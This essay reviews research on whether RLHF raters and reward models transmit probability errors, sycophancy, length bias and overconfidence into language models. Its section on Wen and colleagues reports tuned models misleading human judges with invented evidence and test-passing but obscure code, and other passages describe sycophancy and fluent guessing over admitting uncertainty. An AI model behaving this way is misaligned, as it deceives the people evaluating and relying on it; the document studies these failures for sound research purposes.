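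Random labeling errors also do some damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the winner and loser in a random portion of the pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap in a small model, and swapping about 33% halved it in a larger one. Errors concentrated in the closest pairs did far more harm than the same number in clear-cut pairs, which matters here because a subtle reasoning error probably makes a pair close. As the labels got noisier, the smaller model's scores also depended more on answer length.

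### How a bias could spread without probability problems

A reward model can learn about base-rate neglect directly from a pair of answers only if the question supplies a base rate and just one of the answers ignores it. Most requests to a chat assistant, such as writing an email, fixing some code or planning a holiday, offer no opportunity for the error, and everyday questions about risk seldom give all the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. Textbook probability problems are therefore probably rare in general-purpose preference data, unless somebody adds them deliberately. Even when a question gives the numbers, the model may write two sound answers or two biased ones, and choosing between those doesn't show whether raters prefer sound or biased reasoning.

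The bias could instead spread through general features of the answers. Answer B is fluent, sounds certain, and reaches the conclusion many people expect. If raters reward those qualities in thousands of comparisons about other subjects, the reward model may score B higher for them when a probability problem comes up.

The best evidence that a rater's bias could reach a model concerns a preference for familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer data in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. They measured how typical each answer's wording was by how probable two base models found it. Raters gave answers with more typical wording higher marks for helpfulness, and the relationship was much too strong to be chance. The researchers connect this with findings in psychology that people tend to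 judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

The model in *Verbalized Sampling* adds to the reward the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, multiplied by a weight α. Ideal tuning then raises the starting odds between two otherwise equally good answers to the power 1 + α/λ. If α and λ were both 0.1, starting odds of 3 to 1 would become 9 to 1. The paper reports weights of 0.57 and 0.65, but these relate to the average probability per word, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for whole answers.

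Raters' preference for typical text could amplify a reasoning error even if no rater ever saw a probability problem. If a base model assigns a higher probability to the 90% answer than to the 9% answer, tuning would widen the gap. The same preference can also favor a correct answer. The Linda problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and web pages, so the typical reply may well be correct. The 6,874 pairs were also matched on correctness as judged by raters, so they may include pairs in which raters missed an error.

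The effect on a particular model is uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more preference data does not remove a preference for typical text. But some models lose most of their variety during instruction tuning, before preference tuning starts, and others end up with too much variety.

### Sycophancy and length bias

Unlike base-rate neglect, sycophancy depends on what the user believes. The person who asked about the positive test stated no view, so answer B is biased without being sycophantic. If they had added "I suppose that means 90%", B would also have been sycophantic. If they had added "I suppose that means about 9%", the sycophantic answer would have been correct. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the user's stated view and keeping the numbers the same. A sycophantic model changes its answer to match the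 user's view, while a model that only neglects base rates still gives 90%.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. In the second case, the rater's own bias produces labels that look like a preference for flattery. The researchers conjecture that this is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena, but they have not tested it.

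Length bias is easier to separate out, because comparing answers of the same length removes it. Answer A has to count the healthy people who test positive, so it will often be longer than a bare "90%". A rater who likes long answers would then tend to choose A, and the labels would understate how much base-rate neglect appeals to raters. If the wrong answer is padded with reassuring medical detail, however, it could be the longer one, and the labels would then overstate that appeal.

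### Whether RLHF made wrong answers harder to detect

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) went beyond reward models and tested whether tuning changed what people believed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they used RLHF to tune two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The figures below are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

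| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of correct answers hardly rose. The question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

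Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passages, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

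Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, with a newer model, complete passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the size of the effect and the realism of the setup.

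The figures for human judges still hold for those particular models. They show what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and raters can't tell whether it is true. A rater who cannot work through Bayes' rule may be in a similar position when choosing between 9% and 90%. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but none of its tasks tested base-rate neglect or any other classic bias, so it does not show whether raters prefer those errors.

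### An experiment that would settle the matter

Horter and colleagues have come closest to a direct test. They took two collections of questions designed to expose cognitive biases and turned each question into a pair of answers, one sound and one biased. The smaller collection has 205 questions on eight biases, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence. They labeled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. This simulates strongly biased raters, so it can show how such labels would affect a model but not whether real raters would give them.

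A decisive experiment would first measure the preference, using pairs of answers that differ in one step of reasoning and the conclusion that follows from it but match in length, tone, certainty and practical advice. In the medical example, both answers could recommend a second test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a technique that would help make such pairs. A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature under study, then rewrites the result to remove it. The comparison uses the two rewritten versions, so both show traces of rewriting. A separate set of pairs would keep the reasoning the same and vary only fluency or certainty.

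The raters should come from the vendors that developers use, work under the usual instructions and time limits, and see these pairs mixed in with ordinary ones. If the labels were independent, about 200 would usually be enough to tell a 60% preference from an even split. Labels from the same rater or about the same problem are correlated, so the experiment would need more.

Asking raters to explain their choices would not reliably show whether the reasoning error had persuaded them. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, and sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. A better check is to have raters solve similar problems afterwards and see whether those who chose the biased answers make the same error.

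The researchers would then tune several copies of one instruction-tuned model, with the same λ and the same ordinary preference data. One copy would get no other data. The others would also get the new pairs, with either the raters' real labels, labels that always favour the sound answer, or random labels. The random-label run is necessary because training on additional probability problems might change the model regardless of the labels. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance, and changing the number of new pairs would show whether a realistically small number has any effect.

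A further comparison could test whether a model learns the bias indirectly, from labels that favor general features such as fluency or confidence. Researchers would train one model on ordinary preference data with no probability problems, and another on the same data after balancing the pairs so that fluent or confident answers win no more often than others. If the first model showed more base-rate neglect, it would have learned the bias through those general features.

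The final test needs unfamiliar problems, perhaps about spam filters or faulty machines, and some problems on which different bad habits lead to different answers. For example, suppose a medical test detects 30% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and half of those tested are ill. Someone who tests positive then has about a 97% chance of being ill. A model that has learned to repeat the detection rate will answer 30%, while one that has learned to give high figures will come close to the right answer.

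The claim would hold for these raters and this model if raters mostly chose the biased answers and their labels led to more errors on the new problems than either the coin-toss labels or no extra pairs. If raters mostly chose the sound answers, their labels should reduce the bias, by the same arithmetic that turns 60% into 57 to 1. Raters might also prefer the biased answers without a realistic number of their labels changing the model's reasoning. Developers would then have little reason to worry about this route.

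## Whether raters and reward models prefer overconfident answers

Critics of preference tuning often treat it as settled that raters reward confidence. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, so models learn to assert things they have no grounds for. One of DeVilling's examples is a model that tells a customer to expect a parcel in three to five days, although it has no access to delivery records.

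The essay is a work of philosophy and takes its account of raters from other people's research. It also fails to distinguish several possibilities that need separate tests. Raters might like answers that declare certainty, which would teach a model to write "I'm certain". They might dislike answers that hedge, which would teach it to state everything without qualification. Or they might overlook mistakes in assertive prose, in which case wrong answers can win even when no rater cares about tone.

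### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of judging how much people know by how sure they sound. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked participants to compare two imaginary financial analysts who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One analyst's estimates were moderate and well calibrated, while the other's were too extreme. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident analyst and assume that analyst knew more.

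Preferring confident answers is often sensible. People who know a subject well are usually surer about it, so confidence is a useful clue for a listener who has no better one. But confidence is misleading when it has little to do with the speaker's accuracy and the listener cannot check the answer.

There is some evidence that the heuristic works for language models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked the models to express how sure they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% expected from guessing. The confident answers therefore deserved more trust than the hedged ones, but almost half of them were wrong.

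### Mistakes in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how an assertive tone affects people's judgement. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts contained a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and the rest did not specify a tone.

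One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A second group looked for particular faults, including factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the second group and the researchers each found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
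|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth in neutral ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. They also often missed when an assertive answer misrepresented the prompt, for example by changing a detail of the news article. They found this in 2.6% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%.

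The researchers' figures have some weaknesses. Each row has at most about 60 answers, so the apparent rise in real errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. And the researchers had designed the study, so they were not independent judges. But sampling error cannot explain the 22-point gap in the assertive row. The crowdworkers missed those errors even though they were instructed to look for mistakes, and a rater who only has to say which answer is better has less reason to look anything up.

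Crowdworkers' quality scores correlated strongly (0.68) with other crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, because a good answer may also seem assertive. Deliberately changing the tone gives a better idea of the cause. Instructions to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while instructions to be cautious produced the lowest-rated answers.

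Some of those cautious answers deserved their low scores. When a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. People who mark such answers down are reacting to the poor help as well as the uncertainty.

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of fault lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model that doesn't know the answer could therefore score higher by guessing fluently than by declining, especially if the guess sounds assertive enough that raters don't notice the error.

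### Hedges in preference labels

Zhou and colleagues checked whether existing labels favoured confident answers in four public datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and its labelled summaries, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and a synthetic set of paired answers to instructions. They counted hedges and "strengtheners", their name for phrases that declare certainty, such as "I'm certain it's".

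Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. A text with a hedge was therefore chosen about 47% of the time, and a text with a strengthener about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than texts with strengtheners and 9% more often than texts with hedges, while texts with strengtheners beat texts with hedges by 8%.

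Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but in these figures raters chose plain statements over text with either strengtheners or hedges, and hedges came last. The strong claim that raters favour declared certainty is therefore wrong, at least in these datasets, but the milder claim that they dislike hedges still holds. The dislike is small, since even on the most generous reading a 9% advantage is a split of about 55 to 45. Strong tuning can still turn a majority of that size into a strong tendency in the model.

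A dislike of hedges is enough to favour overconfident answers, because people read unhedged statements as confident. It could also penalise sound reasoning about probability. A careful reply to the medical question would add that 9% is too low for a patient with symptoms, and raters who treat that qualification like any other hedge would like the reply less.

The counts don't prove that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Zhou and colleagues found the phrases by pattern matching and did not hold the quality of the answers constant. In their own test of nine models, hedged answers were right much less often than confident ones, so a rater who cared only about accuracy might also have rejected more of the hedged answers. The labels in the synthetic dataset may also be weak evidence about human raters.

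Even an unbiased rater might reject most hedges. Suppose two replies name the same capital city, one plainly and one with "I'm not sure, but maybe". The plain reply is better if the city is right, because it saves the reader from checking, but the hedged reply is better if the city is wrong, because it warns the reader. If the model was right 70% of the time, raters who knew the truth and followed this rule would choose the plain reply 70% of the time. They would show a bias only if they also preferred the plain reply when it was wrong. None of the human studies here compares raters' preferences for hedged and plain versions of the same answer, across both right and wrong answers.

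### How far people rely on hedged and unhedged answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use confident and hedged answers. Participants took a quiz about the capitals of obscure countries with help from an AI called Marvin, and for each question chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. In the simplest version, 25 people saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", without the city. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening declared certainty and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Plain openings, with no marker of certainty or doubt, were relied on almost as often as certain ones, which is evidence that people hear plain statements as confident.

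Moderate phrases fell in between. People relied on answers that began with "I believe it's" and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64% of the time, but on those that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. A model can therefore express moderate doubt in phrases that people don't treat as a warning against relying on its answer.

In longer versions, participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and found out each time whether Marvin was right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, people made the best choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the best choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin was by then hedging every wrong answer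 and no right ones. When Marvin hedged five right answers early on, people made the best choice in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones.

Each version had only 25 participants. Reliance also differs from preference, since someone who looks up a hedged answer may still be grateful for the warning. The experiments show that early overconfidence did more lasting damage than early underconfidence, even though unnecessary hedges did more harm at the time. A rater who judges a single exchange sees the immediate harm from a hedge but not the later damage a confident mistake may do.

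### What reward models make of confidence

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained a public reward model on the same four datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave this model questions about capital cities, followed by the kinds of opening that Marvin used. They averaged the model's scores for each kind of opening and compared the averages with the share of openings that people had relied on.

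| Opening of the reply | Average reward score | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Declares certainty | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedges | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The reward model scored plain openings much higher than the others, although people relied on them slightly less than on openings that expressed certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, a plain opening would be preferred to one that expressed certainty 96% of the time and to a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual choices were close to even.

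Some of this difference comes from the test. The openings differed only in phrasing, while the dataset texts differed in many other ways that could have hidden a strong dislike of hedges. The replies also stopped before naming a city, so they looked unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The scores show that this reward model penalised expressions of doubt, but they are a poor measure of how heavily it would penalise a hedge in a finished answer.

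Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on complete answers from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to each prompt to finish with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer, one ending in a random score from 7 to 10 and the other in a random score from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in reward had to come from the score. The reward models were ArmoRM, which is a conventional one, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can serve as a reward model because it was tuned with DPO.

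Both models tended to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one. This might be reasonable for the better answers, which deserve more confidence, but the models did the same with the worse answers, where high confidence should usually count against the writer. When the researchers attached low confidence scores to the better answers and high ones to the worse answers, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

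This is the cleanest evidence in the debate because only confidence varies, but it concerns reward models, not people. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets seldom contain prompts that ask for a confidence score, so the reward models can't have learned much from raters comparing a confidence score of 9 with a 2. They may have generalised from raters' dislike of hedging, or they may associate high numbers with good things, as in reviews. In the second case, the preference for high confidence would come from pretraining rather than from raters.

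### Whether reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people who saw the two versions side by side chose it 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose the longer, padded answer 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time.

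Reward models exaggerated only some human preferences. They chose answers formatted as lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often. AI judges, however, chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, while people split about evenly. Whether a model exaggerates a human preference evidently depends on the preference and the kind of model.

The closest feature to overconfidence that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested is vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims with little detail. They did not test confidence or hedging, so their study is evidence only by analogy. A vague answer can still sound completely confident while giving the reader few specific statements to check. Reward models preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and more than half of their choices on these pairs disagreed with the human majority. The researchers judged these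 pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

Together with the results from OpenAssistant's model, this makes exaggeration plausible for hedges too. A direct test would use the same method, with people and reward models both judging pairs of answers that differ only in one hedge. Some pairs would be correct and others incorrect. If people preferred wrong answers with hedges but reward models scored them lower, the labels would be an unlikely source of the fault.

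### Confidence before and after tuning

A bias in the reward should show up in the tuned model. Zhou and colleagues compared a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an RLHF-tuned model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The GPT-3 comparison is more useful because it suggests that the change came after instruction tuning. But OpenAI didn't train these models as a controlled experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed.

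The reversal also doesn't quite fit the labels. Raters in the four datasets preferred plain statements to strengtheners, so tuning on such labels should make both hedges and strengtheners rarer. However, Zhou and colleagues' prompts mostly asked for some expression of certainty, and if a model has to choose between a hedge and a strengthener, this tuning would push it towards the strengthener.

Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of public models commonsense questions and had them state their confidence as a number. Each pair consisted of an instruction-tuned model and its preference-tuned successor. The instruction-tuned models gave scores across much of the scale, while their successors mostly gave scores near the top. This held for both RLHF and DPO.

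Higher confidence is justified if accuracy has risen as well. Leng and colleagues also ran RLHF themselves on two models and concluded that it generally harmed calibration, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. When the model reasoned step by step on a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. For Mistral 7B, the error rose on five of six tests when the model answered directly, but always by less than 0.02.

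One of their additional runs is more informative than these averages. It used the same ordinary reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward depended partly on the score the model gave. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average confidence if the model was not underconfident in any group of answers. Otherwise, the true average is lower.

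| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| Common sense, ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| Common sense, RLHF with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | almost 100% |
| Popular misconceptions, before RLHF | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87% |
| Popular misconceptions, ordinary RLHF | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89% |
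| Popular misconceptions, RLHF with confidence requests | 44.1% | 0.548 | 99% |

Ordinary RLHF raised confidence by a point or two and accuracy by about five, so calibration improved. Once the reward covered stated confidence, the model stated nearly maximum confidence on every question, including those about popular misconceptions, most of which it got wrong. These results are good evidence that a reward model's preference for high confidence can pass into a tuned model. They also suggest that this preference does little harm to numerical confidence when the model is never asked to state it during training. Leng and colleagues devised two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C, which reduced the calibration error.

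The best-known result on tuning and calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested the model on multiple-choice questions before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. OpenAI measured the probability the model gave to each answer letter, not anything it wrote about its confidence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. This doesn't prove that RLHF makes models overconfident, though it is often cited as proof, because the training included more than RLHF. Tuning can also sharpen a model's probabilities by favouring higher-scoring answers, even if no rater cares how confident an answer sounds.

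The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can differ widely from the confidence it states. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked out puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions and was right 53% of the time. The probabilities behind its choices averaged 97%, but when the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, it gave its chosen piece an average of 55%. The model could report its uncertainty fairly well when asked, so measuring only the probabilities would have made it look far more overconfident than its stated estimates did.

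DeVilling describes the opposite problem. A model's probabilities might be perfectly calibrated, averaging 70% on a set of questions where it gets 70% right, while it still answers every question with a flat "The answer is X". A reader couldn't tell the safe answers from the doubtful ones. A dislike of hedges would encourage this kind of overconfidence, and calibration error computed from probabilities cannot detect it.

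### Reliance in other languages

Almost all of this evidence comes from English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the quiz about capitals with bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Each person answered half the questions in English and half in the other language, and so judged confident and hedged openings in both.

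Participants relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% that Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because the phrases and participants were different. Participants also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is weaker evidence that the speaker has doubts.

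The models followed the same convention. When prompts asked GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, whereas nearly all of those in English were moderate or strong. GPT-4o's tuning therefore didn't remove hedges in every language. Despite the extra hedges, the estimated risk of people relying on a confident wrong answer was higher in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers that were wrong by the share of strongly confident openings that people relied on, and got 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese.

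The study measured reliance, not preference. But if speakers of one language pay little attention to hedges, raters working in that language may have little reason to mark down hedged answers. A company that collects its labels mainly in English might then be teaching its models English speakers' dislike of hedges. Published labels in several languages could show whether this happens.

### When people reject a confident verdict

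People sometimes reject a confident AI's judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 people short written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, about half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed lie-detecting AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and varied its confidence in each verdict.

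Loconte and colleagues expected people to follow the more accurate AI most closely when it was confident. People did follow the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one, but the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Human involvement either made the AI's judgements worse or left them no better. The researchers attributed this partly to participants overestimating their ability to spot lies, and partly to a general assumption that others are honest and the social consequences of accusing someone.

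Some of the effect may be an artefact of the slider participants used to answer. A person with a moderate opinion will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one, even if the AI's confidence has no effect on them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more confident answers are more persuasive.

The result probably differs from the quiz's because people trusted their own judgment more. Hardly anyone has a view about the capital of Palau, so people had little to go on except Marvin's tone, but most people think they can tell when someone is lying. A question about a positive medical test may be closer to judging whether someone is lying, because 90% feels obviously right to many people. Stating the correct answer, 9%, more assertively might not sway a rater who already believes 90%. This is a guess from two rather different experiments, but it is a reason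 not to assume that confidence and base-rate neglect always pull raters in the same direction.

### Hedges in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues made the newest measurements of how often models reveal uncertainty and how people respond to it. In their puzzle, a person sees the target pattern and describes each piece, and the AI chooses among 24 similar pieces. When given pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. All three used general hedges less than 1% of the time. Adding look-alike pieces made the models much less accurate but hardly raised the uncertainty they reported when asked.

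Models newer than those of 2023 are therefore still reluctant to express doubt, at least in this family and on this task. The study did not include versions of the models from before preference tuning, so it cannot show whether raters caused the reluctance. The models also often failed to recognize that they were choosing between look-alikes, which explains some of the missing doubt.

Poelitz and colleagues then showed 210 people recorded turns by GPT-4.1 and asked what they would do next. Most participants could not see which piece the AI had placed and had to judge from its message. Each participant saw one of five versions.

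| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

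With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description made them much better at telling the two apart, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further and lowered acceptance of correct moves by only five points. These participants used the expressed uncertainty to catch mistakes and were not offended by it.

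The researchers could place those hedges well only because they knew which moves were wrong. When the hedges were based on the model's reported uncertainty instead, acceptance of wrong moves fell by seven points compared with the description alone, but acceptance of correct moves fell by more than 18 points. On the turns in this experiment, the model's reported confidence was no better than chance at separating its right choices from its wrong ones.

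Hedges like these make a model less useful, so it would be fair for a rater to mark them down. If many of the hedges raters see are badly placed, that experience may partly explain the small penalty for hedging in the preference labels. A reward model trained on those labels could still penalise all hedges equally, including those that would help a reader notice a mistake.

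## Whether raters prefer base-rate neglect and other probability errors

A rater who likes confident prose may choose answer B, the 90% answer, without having any view about base rates. Raters reward base-rate neglect itself only if they prefer B even when answer A is equally fluent and confident.

None of the studies discussed here used real raters and real model answers to test whether raters prefer base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, or mistakes about sample size, such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one. Horter and colleagues simulated their biased labels, so their experiment can't show what real raters prefer. The nearest evidence comes from psychologists who showed people arguments for and against a rule of probability or choice.

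### Making an error and preferring it

Most experiments on bias count the wrong answers that people give unaided, whereas a rater sees both answers and may recognise the sound one.

A rough formula separates making the error from sticking to it. Suppose a share e of raters would make the error unaided, and a share u of those people are unmoved when they read the sound answer. If everybody else chooses the sound answer, then:

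share preferring the biased answer = e × u

Among Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, e was 0.6, so most such people would choose answer B only if u was above 0.83. This is only a guide, because the formula leaves out people who would have been right on their own but were misled by reading answer B, and it assumes that the 19% who said 1% would all choose A. Psychologists have measured e for dozens of problems but u for very few.

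Tests of chatbots have also mostly measured e. Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, gave the Linda problem to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, 68 times each. They also wrote a new problem about Mary, a vegetarian science student with three dogs, and asked whether she was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in environmental causes. ChatGPT got the two-option Linda problem right 98.5% of the time, often mentioning the original experiment, but got the Mary problem right only 42.6% of the time. Gemini got Linda right 92.6% of the time and Mary 58.8%, and gave no clear answer in another 32.4% of the Mary trials.

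Those chatbots are long out of date, but their scores can be used to estimate how often a rater could have chosen between a right and a wrong reply, though not which one the rater would have chosen. If ChatGPT's replies were independent, exactly one of two replies would have been right 49% of the time for the Mary problem, but only 3% of the time for the Linda problem. Once a model nearly always gets a problem right, raters seldom see a pair in which their view of the error could affect their choice.

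### Two arguments side by side

Tversky and Kahneman came closest to measuring what a preference label records. When they showed 58 students a valid and an invalid argument about Linda, 65% found the invalid one more convincing. The valid argument was explicit and included the point that some women bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 77%, so we can be fairly confident that a majority favors the invalid argument, but not about how large that majority is.

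They ran a similar test with their die game, in which the longer sequence can never win when the shorter one loses. They gave 88 students one argument making that point and another favouring the longer sequence because a larger share of it was green, and asked which, if either, was correct. The valid argument was chosen by 76% of the students.

| Problem | Made the error when asked directly | Chose the invalid argument |
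|---|---|---|
| Linda | 85% of 142 | 65% of 58 |
| Die game, imaginary stakes | 62% of 135 | at most 24% of 88 |

Different students took part in each test, so the table doesn't show whether any one student made the error and then changed their mind. Still, dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough value for u of 0.76 for Linda and at most 0.39 for the die game. Seeing the valid argument seems to have helped in both cases, but it won over most people only in the die game.

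Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the dice and the betting, which draw attention to the conditions under which each bet pays. Betting also helped a little with the Linda problem. When 60 students chose which statement about her to bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with 85% without betting.

Their interviews suggest why people may not choose a valid argument. Students without statistical training generally noticed that one group contained the other and accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, but did not treat it as decisive. One admitted the rule was valid but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A rater could say this with more reason, because developers do ask raters for their opinion.

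The medical question resembles both problems. Answer A counts sick and healthy people in a group of 1,000, which is close to the reasoning that won in the die game. But the person asking is a particular patient with a frightening result, and answer B fits that story the way feminism fits Linda. Answer A would probably do worse if it only quoted Bayes' rule instead of counting.

### Explanations that fail to persuade

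Other experiments tested whether people change their minds after reading an argument. The best known concerns a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised to challenge a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. In one common version, a lottery has 100 tickets and a player makes two choices.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
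| First choice, risky option | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the player takes. Under Savage's axiom, the player should ignore them. The two choices are then identical, so anyone who takes the safe option in one should take it in the other. But many people take the certain million in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Allais defended them, arguing that a careful person may reasonably give extra weight to certainty.

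Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, had 29 people make the choices in Allais's problem, read an argument against the position they had taken, and choose again. In the second round, 17 chose as Allais would. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, add that participants found Allais's argument at least as compelling as Savage's and did not tend to switch to choices that follow Savage's axiom.

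If people responded to answer A as they did to Savage's argument, many who began with 90% would still answer 90%. But the comparison is weak, because Allais had a reasonable case, while answer B comes from confusing two probabilities. People who reject a contested rule of choice may well accept a correct count.

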